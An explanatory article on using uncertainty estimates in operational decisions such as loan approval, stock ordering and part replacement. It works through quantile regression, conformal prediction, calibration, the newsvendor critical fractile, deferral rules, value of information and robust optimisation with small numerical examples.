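# Uncertainty estimates in operational decisions: credit, demand forecasting and maintenance

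## Predictions, uncertainty estimates and operational decisions

Operations research uses data and mathematics to make better decisions. *Operations Research & Analytics*, an overview by INFORMS, the field's professional society, describes it as a scientific process that turns data into insights. Much of the work concerns choices that an organisation makes thousands of times in nearly the same form, so even a small improvement in the decision rule pays for itself.

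Operational decisions include whether to lend, how much to stock and when to replace a part. In each, a person or system acts on a model's prediction, and errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other. The prediction is often a point forecast, a single number with no indication of how wrong it may be. Many models can also supply an uncertainty estimate, which is any output that indicates how far off the prediction may be. An accurate uncertainty estimate does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

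### Three recurring decisions

A lender tries to predict whether an applicant will default, then approves the application, refuses it or passes it to a human underwriter. Approving a defaulter loses part of the money lent, while refusing a good borrower loses only the profit on the loan. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a public dataset of 1,000 customers, includes a cost table that assigns a cost of 5 to accepting a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one. Real costs vary from loan to loan. In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025), the loss on a default is proportional to the customer's credit line. The paper defines the cost of a wrong refusal as the lost profit, adjusted for what the bank can expect from lending the same money to an average applicant, who may also default.

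A shop has to order before it knows demand. The textbook version of this is the newsvendor problem, which has one order and one selling period. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) states it with an underage cost for each unit of demand the shop cannot meet and an overage cost for each unit left over. The size of these costs depends on the goods. Leftover stock that keeps can be sold in the next period, but fresh food spoils, so *Subscription-Based Inventory Planning for E-Grocery Retailing* (2024) counts spoilage as well as holding costs. In the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, a contest on weekly orders for 599 store–product pairs, a lost sale costs 1.0 and a unit still on the shelf at the end of the week costs 0.2. Szabłowski (2026), in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*, describes the winning entry and a problem peculiar to stock data, which is that sales are recorded as zero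 when the shelf is empty, regardless of demand. This affects about 10.6% of the contest's weekly records.

For a machine part, the prediction is the remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of operating cycles left before it fails. The decision is whether to replace the part now or leave it running until the next opportunity. Koutas and Straub (2025), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, assign one cost to preventive replacement and a higher cost to replacement after failure, which brings damage or longer downtime. Because replacing early also wastes working life, they judge a policy by its average cost per replacement cycle divided by the average cycle length. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) uses a rule that calls for intervention on every engine with a predicted RUL of 30 cycles or fewer. On one standard test set, the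 rule produced three unnecessary interventions and missed one engine.

### The forms an estimate takes

Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*. A fault classifier may put a 90% probability on a particular fault in a bearing. A life model may predict that the bearing has 120 ± 15 weeks left, with 95% probability. A quantile is a value that the outcome stays below with a stated probability, so the upper end of that interval, 135 weeks, is the 97.5% quantile. A full distribution attaches a probability to every possible outcome, and one can calculate quantiles and intervals from it. A prediction set is a list of plausible outcomes. For a loan, it might contain only "repays", only "defaults", or both if the model cannot rule out either.

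The kind of uncertainty estimate a decision-maker needs depends on their goal. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that maximising the average result requires a probability distribution, but a well-chosen set of possible outcomes is enough to maximise the result they can count on with a given probability, such as 95%.

An estimate can combine two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the right model. Suppose a lender estimates a 20% default risk for each of two applicants. The first estimate is based on 10,000 similar borrowers, of whom 2,000 defaulted, so the true risk is close to 20%. The second is based on ten borrowers, of whom two defaulted, so the true risk could easily be 5% or 45%. The 20% figure alone does not show this difference, or that more data would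 help only with the second applicant.

Nemani and colleagues think aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be completely separated only in some cases, and they note that commercial tools often output only the total. The division also depends on the model. Defaults that seem random to a lender who never asks about income look more predictable to one who does, and Nemani and colleagues accordingly count missing input features as a source of epistemic uncertainty. A model needs more than a single distribution to represent both kinds of uncertainty. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods, list the main options as a distribution over distributions or a set of candidate distributions, called a "credal set".

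### How models produce the estimates

Four methods are common, and small hypothetical numbers are enough to show how each works.

Quantile regression changes the penalty used to train a model, usually to the pinball loss. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) gives the formula for any quantile α. The penalty per unit of error is α when the forecast is below the outcome and 1 − α when it is above. If α = 0.9 and actual demand is 100, a forecast of 90 has a penalty of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a forecast of 110 has a penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Training with this penalty pushes the forecast upwards until demand exceeds it only about one time in ten. Because the predicted quantiles depend on the inputs, the gap between the 50% and 90% quantiles can be wider for a volatile product than for a steady one.

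An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose three networks put the RUL of an engine at 100, 120 and 140 cycles, each with a standard deviation of 10. The combined forecast is 120. The total variance is the average variance within the networks plus the variance between their means:

- within: 10² = 100, the aleatoric part;
- between: (20² + 0² + 20²) / 3 ≈ 267, the epistemic part.

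That makes about 367, or a standard deviation of 19 cycles, nearly twice what any one of the networks gave.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time and runs the same case repeatedly. Four runs on one loan applicant might return default probabilities of 12%, 18%, 22% and 28%, which have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The method is attractive because it takes less computation than a traditional Bayesian neural network, which keeps a distribution over all its parameters.

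Split conformal prediction builds intervals around a model's forecasts using only the model's errors on cases it did not train on. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the method. The user chooses an error rate α, say 10%, sorts the n absolute errors from smallest to largest, and takes the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 19 held-out weeks, this is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 12 units, a forecast of 80 becomes an interval from 68 to 92. Such intervals contain the outcome at least 90% of the time, however bad the model, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The 90% is an average over all cases, so the intervals can contain the outcome more often than that for easy cases and less often for hard ones.

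For a yes-or-no outcome, the same procedure produces a set of outcomes. The error is one minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the quantile of those errors is 0.7, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 30%. An applicant with a default probability of 10% gets the set "repays", and one with 40% gets both outcomes.

A plain conformal interval around a point forecast has the same width in every case, so a forecast of 300 units would get the same 12 units on either side as a forecast of 80. Romano and colleagues call this constant width a major limitation, and *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (2026) makes the same point about the standard method. The interval provides a fixed margin with a coverage guarantee, but no case-specific uncertainty, meaning an estimate that differs from one applicant, product or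 machine to the next.

Romano and colleagues fix this by taking the two outer quantiles from a quantile regression and adjusting both by the same constant, calculated from held-out errors. On simulated data with uneven scatter and a 90% coverage target, the plain method gave intervals 2.91 long, while the intervals from the revised method averaged 1.99. Both covered about 91% of outcomes. An older adaptive variant reduced the length only to 2.86, so varying the width helps little unless the model accurately estimates where the scatter is large.

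Organisations can add uncertainty estimates to forecasting systems they already run. In *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026) turned the past errors of three standard forecasting models into probability distributions for 14,407 monthly series. These distributions scored up to 4.6% better than the models' default bell-curve distributions on a standard accuracy measure. Errors left over from fitting the model, which take almost no extra work to obtain, gave better results than errors on fresh data in 11 of 12 combinations of model and method. The 4.6% is an improvement in forecast quality, not a financial gain.

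### Calibration and sharpness

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Simeone points out that even a forecaster who ignores the case at hand and always quotes the overall rate is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 10% of a bank's customers default. One model gives every customer a 10% probability of default. Another gives half of them 2% and the other half 18%, and these match the default rates in the two groups. Both models are calibrated, but the bank can use only the second to distinguish between applicants.

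The second model is sharper, meaning that its forecasts are more concentrated, with probabilities nearer to 0 or 1 and narrower intervals. A model that is calibrated but not sharp leaves the user with the same action for everyone. But any model can output narrower intervals, so the usual aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. The drop in interval length from 2.91 to 1.99 was a gain of this kind, because coverage hardly changed.

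### From a computed number to a decision

Zaborowski and colleagues observe that forecasting software increasingly supplies uncertainty estimates, but that people often still provide or use only the point forecast. Hofman and colleagues also describe the practical use of uncertainty estimates as limited. An estimate can be dropped at any of four stages before a decision is made.

An uncertainty estimate may be computed but not used to make the decision. *CloudCons* (2026) is a benchmark for packing cloud-computing workloads onto fewer physical machines. It scores the models' intervals for coverage and width, but the optimisers that place the workloads rely mainly on point forecasts.

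At the second stage, a person sees the estimate. A maintenance planner who sees "120 ± 15 weeks" on a chart may or may not book the replacement earlier, but nothing in the system depends on the 15. At the third stage, the estimate feeds an alert or a dashboard. For example, a screen might mark every engine whose interval includes the 30-cycle limit. An engineer then looks at the marked engines and decides what to do.

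At the last stage, an explicit decision rule takes the uncertainty estimate as an input and maps the model's output to an action. In Koutas and Straub's set-up, a policy takes the whole remaining useful life (RUL) distribution at every decision time and returns either "do nothing" or "replace". A simple policy of this kind replaces the part when the probability of failure within a set period exceeds a threshold. Deferral, which passes an uncertain case to a person or a further check, also belongs to this stage if the rule triggers it. Similarly, the turbofan study proposes extra diagnostics for uncertain predictions near the limit.

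The stage at which an uncertainty estimate is used determines what kind of evidence can show whether it helps. If a rule converts the estimate into a decision, a researcher can apply the rule to recorded cases and add up what its decisions would have cost. When the estimate goes to a planner or an engineer, its effect depends on how that person responds, which researchers have to observe.

### The comparison that isolates case-by-case estimates

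Even with a decision rule, a study's result depends on its baseline. The simplest baseline is to act on the point forecast without adjusting it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which evaluates forecasting models by inventory cost, the simulated shop orders exactly the number forecast, although shortages and overstocking have separate costs.

A better alternative is a tuned fixed margin, which is a single safety allowance or threshold used for all cases and chosen to minimise cost on past data. The winning VN2 entry comes close. Szabłowski added a buffer to each point forecast and tuned a single number, shared by all 599 store–product pairs, to minimise total cost over past weeks. The buffer varies in units because it also grows with the square root of the forecast, but it ignores how erratic a particular product's demand has been. If shortages and leftovers cost the same, the buffer would shrink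 to zero. The entry's total cost was 13.2% below that of the contest's benchmark, but the benchmark used a different forecast as well as a different ordering rule, so this difference does not isolate the buffer's effect.

Maintenance and lending offer the same options. A maintenance team can replace a part at the last stop before its predicted failure, whenever its predicted remaining useful life (RUL) falls below one tuned limit, or earlier for engines whose predictions are less certain. The options are harder to distinguish in lending because the usual prediction is already a probability. A lender can approve every loan where repayment is more likely than default, or adjust the cut-off to suit the costs and apply it to all applicants. It uses case-specific uncertainty when it also considers how far it can trust the probability for a particular applicant.

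A hypothetical case shows the problem with using a forecast without an uncertainty estimate. A shop sells two products, each with a forecast of 100 units. Demand for the steady product is equally likely to be 90, 100 or 110 units, and demand for the volatile one is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120. Each unit short costs the shop 5, and each unit left over costs 1.

| Rule | Order, steady product | Order, volatile product | Average cost |
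|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 100 | 100 | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| Tuned fixed margin | 120 | 120 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Case-specific, correct | 110 | 120 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Case-specific, wrong way round | 120 | 110 | 20 + 30 = 50 |

With the same margin for both products, the lowest possible cost is 40. Comparing only the point forecast with the correct case-specific rule would suggest that uncertainty estimates had halved the cost, from 60 to 30. But the shop could have achieved two-thirds of that saving by tuning a single margin for both products. If the products had been equally steady, a single margin would have achieved all of it.

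The last row is more troubling. The model identifies the steady product as the volatile one, and its estimates leave the shop worse off than a single margin would. The estimates would still look like a success if they were compared only with the point forecast, at 50 against 60.

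## When an uncertainty estimate should change a decision

The shop in that table knew how much demand varied for each product, so it could find the best orders by trying each possible order. The general method, called the expected-cost rule, is to multiply the cost of each action under every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the lowest total.

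By the same rule, an uncertainty estimate cannot lower the cost, however accurate it is, if the best action is the same for every value it might take. For example, a shop that can order only full pallets of 500 units and expects to sell 450 should order one pallet whether the standard deviation of demand is 5 units or 20.

### How much to stock

Most shops can adjust their orders more finely than that. Write cu for the cost of each unit short and co for the cost of each unit left over, and suppose the shop has provisionally settled on an order of Q units. One more unit saves cu if demand exceeds Q and costs co if it does not. If F(Q) is the probability that demand is Q or less, the extra unit is worth ordering as long as

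cu × (1 − F(Q)) > co × F(Q).

The shop should stop adding units when the two sides are equal, which happens at

F(Q) = cu / (cu + co).

The fraction on the right is the critical fractile. *Notes on the Newsvendor Model*, from a course at the University of Athens, derives the same condition with calculus and shows that expected cost is convex in the order quantity, so an order that meets the condition has the lowest expected cost.

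Suppose a shop's demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100, and a unit short costs as much as a unit left over. The critical fractile is then 1/2, so the shop should order the median, which is 100 whatever the spread. If the shop learns that the standard deviation of demand is 40 and not 10, its expected cost from shortages and leftovers is four times what it thought, but it should still order 100.

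With cu = 4 and co = 2, the critical fractile is 2/3, and the best order is 0.43 standard deviations above the mean. That is about 104 units at a standard deviation of 10, and 117 at 40. *The Newsvendor problem* (Rossi) derives a closed formula for the expected cost of any order under normal demand, which can be used to calculate what this adjustment saves. At a standard deviation of 10, the expected mismatch cost (shortages plus leftovers) is 23.9 when ordering the mean and 21.8 with the best order, a saving of about 9%. The percentage is the same at every standard deviation. If cu rises to 18, the critical fractile is 0.9 and the saving is about 56%.

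These are percentages of the mismatch cost, which may be a small part of the business. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Determination of Expected Profit for Newsboy for Uniform Demand* gives a formula for converting them into changes in expected profit. Suppose an item costs 6 and sells for 10, or for 4 if left over, so cu = 4 and co = 2. At a standard deviation of 10, the best order raises expected profit from 376.1 to 378.2, about 0.6%.

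The analysis so far compares the best order with a plain point forecast. An example of a shop with two products shows how much a single tuned margin would achieve. Both products have a mean demand of 100, but one has a standard deviation of 10 and the other 40. The table gives the average mismatch cost per product.

| Cost per unit short / left over | Order the mean | One tuned margin for both | Best order for each |
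|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 2 | 59.8 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 18 / 2 | 199.5 | 112.0 | 87.7 |

Knowing each product's spread saves about 3% beyond the single margin when the costs are 4 and 2, and about 22% when they are 18 and 2. So case-specific uncertainty estimates are worth most when the costs are very unequal and the products differ a lot in predictability.

Lopsided costs also make a bad estimate more expensive. Suppose the model puts the volatile product's standard deviation at 20 when it is 40. The resulting order costs about 2% more than the best one when the costs are 4 and 2, and 26% more when they are 18 and 2.

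### Whether to lend, and whether to look again

A lender has less room for adjustment if it can only accept or refuse. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1,000 and a default loses 5,000, the same five-to-one ratio as in the German credit dataset. If the default probability is p, accepting has an expected profit of

1,000 × (1 − p) − 5,000 × p = 1,000 − 6,000p,

and refusing earns nothing. The lender should therefore accept whenever p is below 1/6, or about 16.7%. At 12%, it accepts and expects to earn 280.

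Two applicants, Anna and Ben, each have an estimated default probability of 12%. Anna resembles thousands of past borrowers, so the lender is confident in her estimate. Ben has a thin credit file, and the lender thinks his true default probability is equally likely to be 2% or 22%. His loan has an expected profit of 880 at 2% and an expected loss of 320 at 22%. The average is a profit of 280, the same as for Anna. Expected profit falls linearly as the default probability rises, so only the average probability matters. But if the lender relied on a single model that returned 22% for Ben, instead of averaging, it would reject an applicant whose loan has a positive expected profit.

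Suppose the lender can order a review that reveals which of the two risks Ben is. It would accept him at 2%, refuse him at 22%, and earn 440 on average. This is 160 more than it expects without the review, so the review is worth ordering if it costs less than 160. For Anna, the same review could only confirm the 12%, so it would be worth nothing. A review can also be worthless for a thin file. If Ben's risk were either 9% or 15%, the lender would accept him either way and gain nothing by finding out which.

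In lending, a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty matters only if the lender has a third option besides accepting or refusing, such as gathering more information. A lender that must decide on the spot has no use for one once it has averaged that uncertainty into the probability of default. Similarly, in maintenance, the estimate can help decide whether to inspect a machine part before setting its replacement date, since an inspection is worth paying for only if it could change that date.

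This conclusion assumes that the lender cares only about its average profit. Suppose it lends to 1,000 applicants like Ben, and the same unknown fact determines whether they all have a 2% risk of default or all have a 22% risk. The lender will earn about 880,000 if the risk is 2% and lose about 320,000 if it is 22%. If it lends instead to 1,000 applicants like Anna, whose outcomes are independent, it can expect 120 defaults, give or take about ten, and a profit close to 280,000. The average profit is the same for both groups, but a lender with limited capital would be right to prefer applicants like Anna.

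In 1970, Chow published the classic rule for a third action, in which a classifier may decline to answer. In its simplest form, an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and declining has a loss of c. The classifier should answer only if the more likely class has a probability above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers when the probability of default is above 80% or below 20%, and declines in between. The accuracy of the probability matters near these thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with this c, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same answer.

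Chow's rule treats Anna and Ben alike because it assumes that deferring a case always costs the same, so the decision depends only on the default probability. This would be right if a review revealed for certain whether an applicant would repay. If such a review cost 300, the lender should use it for every applicant with a default probability between 6% and 70%, including Anna and Ben. A real underwriter can find missing facts about an applicant but cannot foresee a redundancy next year. If the review uncovers only missing facts, the money spent on Anna is wasted. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a deferral cost that can vary by case, which could reflect this difference between applicants. A lender that defers cases by their total uncertainty cannot distinguish missing facts from unforeseeable events.

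Chow's rule also depends on good probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities contain large errors and proposed separate thresholds for each class. The rule also requires someone to judge how much worse a wrong decision is than no decision. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores*, describe two alternatives. An organisation can fix the share of cases it wants to decide automatically and minimise the errors among them, or fix the error rate it will accept and decide as many cases as possible. Either choice still implies a judgement about when a case is worth leaving undecided. A lender that limits reviews to 10% of applications, for example, has in effect decided that the next most doubtful one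 is not worth the underwriter's time.

### What knowledge is worth

The 160 in Ben's case is a value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. Perfect information sets the upper limit. If the lender knew in advance whether each applicant at 12% would repay, it would earn 1,000 from 88% of them, or 880 per applicant on average. That is 600 more than the 280 it expects now, so the review achieves about a quarter of the possible gain. Apart from the cost of getting it, new information never hurts someone who interprets it correctly, because they can always keep their original decision, but a shop that trusts a wrong estimate can end up worse off.

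A related quantity, the value of the stochastic solution, measures the gain from taking uncertainty into account without reducing it. It is the expected cost of acting as if the uncertain quantity will equal its mean, minus the expected cost of the best action given the full distribution. Birge (1982) introduced it in *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs*.

In the stocking problem, the costs determine which of the two values is larger. At a standard deviation of 10 and costs of 4 and 2, the value of the stochastic solution is 2.1 (23.9 minus 21.8), while perfect information would save a further 21.8, so the shop should spend money on better forecasts before working on the margin. With costs of 18 and 2, the shop loses more by ignoring the uncertainty than from the uncertainty itself, because the value of the stochastic solution is 44.7 and perfect information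 would save only another 35.1.

Birge's measure compares a decision with acting on the mean, so it includes the savings from a tuned fixed margin. In the two-product table with costs of 18 and 2, the measure is 111.7 per product, and the single margin saves 87.5 of that.

In some problems the value of the stochastic solution is zero, a property known as certainty equivalence. The standard example is quadratic cost. If an order Q costs (Q − D)² when demand is D, and demand has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected cost is

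(Q − μ)² + σ².

The best order is μ whatever σ is, and the spread adds a cost that no choice of order can remove. Multi-period planning problems can have a similar property. Birge's *Some Conditions for Optimal Deterministic Solutions to Stochastic Dynamic Linear Programs* shows that, under certain conditions, a deterministic method finds the same best plan as more complicated stochastic ones.

Certainty equivalence can fail even when shortages and leftovers cost the same per unit. Suppose demand for a spare part is zero in nine weeks out of ten and 50 units in the tenth, so the mean is 5 and the median is 0. If each unit short or left over costs 1, ordering 5 costs 9 a week on average, while ordering none costs 5. With equal costs, the best order is the median, so the result for normal demand held because its mean and median are equal.

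### When one number is enough

Even without certainty equivalence, a single number can sometimes replace a distribution. At a standard deviation of 10 and costs of 4 and 2, a shop that orders exactly the number forecast would place the best order if the forecast were 104.3, even though that is too high as a forecast of average demand.

Decision-focused learning trains a model to minimise the cost of the decisions based on its forecasts, whereas ordinary training minimises forecast error. For the stocking problem, this amounts to quantile regression, because if each unit short costs cu and each unit left over costs co, the pinball loss at α = cu/(cu + co) is the cost of the shortage or surplus divided by cu + co.

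*Sufficient Decision Proxies for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Veviurko and colleagues, 2025) examines when this approach can work. It compares the expected costs of three decisions: the best possible one, the best one that any single predicted value can lead to, and the one that follows from the mean. Each cost is at least as high as the one before it.

- If the cost is linear in the uncertain quantity, all three are equal and an accurate mean is sufficient. The loan decision is a case of this. Code default as 1 and repayment as 0, and the mean is simply the default probability.
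- In the stocking problem, the mean is not good enough but another number is.
- In some problems, no single number leads to the best decision.

Their example of the last kind is an investor who can put money in a bank at 5% or buy shares, whose return is equally likely to be anything from −100% to +170%. To maximise long-run growth, the investor should keep about 46.5% in the bank. But if the investor relies on a single predicted return, the best choice is to put everything in shares when the prediction is above 5% and everything in the bank when it is below. At exactly 5%, every split looks equally good, so the calculation can't identify the right one. Operational decisions that involve hedging between alternatives can have the same structure. A firm with two spare pumps and two depots may send both pumps to one depot if it relies on a single forecast of where the next failures will happen,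 even though one at each would be better.

A decision-focused forecast uses an uncertainty estimate even if it displays no interval. A model that outputs 104 for a steady product and 117 for a volatile one, both with mean demand of 100, has learned how their spreads differ. Because it uses case-specific uncertainty, the fair comparison is still with a tuned fixed margin. However, a single number is less flexible than a full distribution. If the cost of a shortage rises from 4 to 18, the best order for the steady product becomes 113. The shop could quickly calculate that order from the full distribution, but with only the number 104 it has to retrain the model.

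### Planning for the worst case

The expected-cost rule suits decisions that an organisation makes thousands of times for modest stakes, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. The rule also needs probabilities, and estimated probabilities are never exactly right. But Simeone shows that if forecasts are calibrated, acting on them as if they were true is the best of all policies that use only the forecast. This result holds on average, but not necessarily in any particular case.

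Robust optimisation works without probabilities. The decision-maker specifies a range of outcomes to guard against, called an uncertainty set, and takes the action whose worst result within that set is least bad. This approach is easiest to justify when one bad outcome could be ruinous or when nobody trusts the probabilities. Critics usually object that it is too cautious.

How cautious a worst-case rule is depends on the problem. Suppose the shop guards against any demand between 80.4 and 119.6, the central 95% interval at a standard deviation of 10. If each unit short costs 4 and each unit left over costs 2, an order of 106.5 minimizes the worst-case cost, because running short at the top of the range then costs as much as overstocking at the bottom. The expected cost of that order is only about 2% above the minimum, because both kinds of error cost money and the rule balances them.

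The same approach is much more cautious in lending. Refusing never loses money, so the lender refuses whenever its set of plausible outcomes includes "defaults". If the set must contain the true outcome with 95% probability for each applicant, the lender refuses everyone whose default probability is above 5%, including Anna, whose loan has an expected profit of 280. If the lender instead required a probability of 5/6, the figure implied by the costs, it would make the same decisions as the expected-cost rule. Most of the excess caution therefore comes from the conventional 95%, which is not based on the costs of lending.

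Conformal prediction is a natural source of uncertainty sets because it guarantees coverage. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) work out when it is right to combine a set with a worst-case choice. They consider a decision-maker who wants the highest result that can be counted on with a stated probability, known in finance as the value at risk. If this person knows only that the sets contain the truth with that probability, the best policy is to choose the action with the best worst case in the set. As Simeone also proves, a well-chosen set serves this person as well as the whole distribution would. Such a set contains the outcomes under which the chosen action delivers at least the promised result, and it need not be the smallest set with the right coverage.

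Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, with four possible diagnoses, four possible actions and a score from 0 to 10 for each combination. Doing nothing for a patient with COVID-19 scored 0. Maximising the expected score with calibrated probabilities still led to no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. The set-based rule, with a 2% error rate, brought this below 10% and lowered the average score by less than 5%. In a second test, on film recommendations, the set-based rule led to 75% fewer recommendations of films that users had rated 1 or 2, but lowered average utility by 15%.

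The expected-score rule did better in both tests, by the scores the researchers chose. A defender of that rule could argue that if missing a COVID-19 case is intolerable, its score should be far below 0, and the rule would then avoid it too. That is a good argument when people can agree on the score, but sets are more attractive when they can't, or when an organisation has to promise a certain level of reliability.

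However, this promise holds only on average over all cases. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and prediction sets with 95% coverage, so about 50 sets miss the true outcome. If it accepts 400 applicants and all the misses fall among them, 12.5% of its loans default. Kiyani and colleagues left guarantees for each action to future work, and *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses them. The value at risk also limits only how often results fall short. For anyone who also cares how bad the worst cases are, Simeone recommends the conditional value at risk, which is the average result over the worst few per cent of cases.

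A decision-maker can also use distributionally robust optimisation, which takes a credal set of plausible distributions and chooses the action with the best expected result under the least favourable one. Simeone gives a formula for how large the set must be to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence. For a yes-or-no outcome at 95% confidence, it allows for an error of 47 percentage points with ten similar borrowers, and 1.5 points with 10,000. A lender that observed a default rate of 12% would need records of about 1,000 similar borrowers before the highest plausible rate fell below 16.7%. Epistemic uncertainty therefore affects whether this lender accepts or refuses an applicant, even without a third action. The caution costs the lender an expected 280 on every applicant like Ben, partly because the formula has to hold for any distribution.

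The best way to avoid over-caution is to guard only against errors that the evidence has not ruled out. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that full calibration is unrealistic for forecasts with many possible outcomes, because the data it requires grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Weaker forms of calibration are easier to achieve, and each rules out some of the ways a forecast could be wrong. Their rule picks the policy with the best expected result under the worst of the remaining possibilities, which amounts to worst-case planning when there is no calibration guarantee and to trusting the forecast when it is fully calibrated.

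The right amount of caution falls to zero well before forecasts are fully calibrated, once they meet a condition called decision calibration. Roughly, this requires the forecasts to be right on average within each group of cases that lead to the same action. A lender would check that the average predicted default rate among the applicants it accepts matches their actual default rate, and do the same for those it refuses, as far as it can observe their outcomes. When forecasts meet this condition, the robust rule is the same as the expected-cost rule. In tests on two regression datasets, where the forecasts met only a weaker condition, the robust rule did better than trusting the forecasts when the data shifted in ways that preserved that condition. It did slightly worse when the data had not shifted.

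In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) build conformal uncertainty sets around any point forecast and calculate how much the guaranteed cost rises as the required reliability goes up. A manager can instead set an acceptable cost, and the method then looks for the decision whose overshoot of that cost grows most slowly as the forecast error grows. Under certain conditions, the two approaches lead to the same decisions, so a manager can translate a cost target into a level of reliability.

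Their numerical studies suggest that organisations should improve the point forecast first, and that more flexible set shapes reduce unnecessary caution. They also found that one way of adjusting the sets' width to each case, scaling them by a second model's estimate of the likely error, can backfire if that model adds noise.

### How far the best action could move

An interval's width shows how uncertain the forecast is, but not whether the decision is uncertain. *Signal-Aware Workload Shifting Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictors* (Johnson, Lechowicz and Hajiesmaili, 2025) proposes a way to measure the decision's uncertainty. The problem is when to run a flexible job, such as charging a car or processing a batch of data, given forecasts of electricity prices or carbon emissions with an interval for each time step.

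The decision uncertainty score is the largest difference between the plan that would be best if the point forecasts were correct and the best plan for any sequence of prices within the intervals. The difference between two plans is the size of the change in the share of the job done in each time step, summed over all steps. The score ranges from 0, when no price sequence within the intervals would alter the plan, to 2, when some sequence would move the whole job to other times.

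Suppose a job can run in either of two hours, and switching or spreading the work costs nothing. If the forecast prices are 40 and 100, each give or take 20, the intervals are wide but the first hour is always cheaper, so the score is 0. If the prices are 49 and 51, each give or take 3, the intervals are narrow but either hour could be cheaper, so the score is 2. Ordinary robust optimisation would not reveal this difference, because it plans for the worst case. For a buyer of electricity, the worst case is always that every price is at the top of its interval, and the plan for that case does not show how much the best plan could vary.

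Johnson and colleagues used the score to build an algorithm that follows the forecast when the score is low and moves towards a cautious baseline as the score rises. Earlier methods of this type required the user to set how far to trust the forecast, so they are the closest equivalent in this problem to a fixed margin. In simulations with recorded carbon and price data, the new algorithm improved on the baselines by up to 12.6% on average.

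The score measures how far the plan could move, not how much money is at stake. In the example with prices of 49 and 51, the score is at its maximum, but keeping to the first hour would cost at most 4 more than the best choice. A lender that used this kind of score to refer applicants for review would refer many whose loans were close to break-even either way. The value of information avoids this mistake because it weights each possible change of action by how much it would save, but it requires probabilities, while the score needs only intervals.

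## Benchmark studies: whether better uncertainty scores mean better decisions

The rules in the previous section need probabilities or intervals, so an organisation first has to choose a model to supply them. Researchers usually compare models by a score computed on held-out cases, without considering how the predictions will be used in decisions. The organisation wants the model that leads to the lowest cost, which may not be the one with the best score.

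### The usual scores

Three scores are common for probability forecasts, such as a 10% chance that a borrower will default. Lower is better for all three.

- The negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. It is 0.11 if the borrower repays and 2.30 if the borrower defaults. Had the forecast been 1%, a default would have scored 4.61, so confident mistakes are very expensive.
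- The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with default as 1 and repayment as 0. Here it is 0.01 for repayment and 0.81 for default.
- The expected calibration error groups cases into bins by their forecast, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin it takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and it then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases.

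Many studies also report accuracy, the share of cases in which the outcome that the model considered more likely did occur.

These scores can be misleading, as in the following hypothetical example. As before, a lender earns 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 5,000 on a default, so it accepts anyone whose forecast probability of default is below 16.7%. Half of the applicants are safe, with a default rate of 10%, and half are risky, with a rate of 40%.

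| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for safe applicants | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Forecast for risky applicants | 40% | 70% | 25% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| Average profit per applicant | 0 | 200 | 0 |

Model B has the worst value on all four scores, but it is the only model that lets the lender earn money. Its error is large but concerns applicants the lender should refuse anyway. Model A's small error moves the safe applicants across the 16.7% cutoff, so the lender refuses all of them.

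Model C gives every applicant the overall default rate, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. The lender refuses everyone, and changing the cut-off could only make it accept everyone instead.

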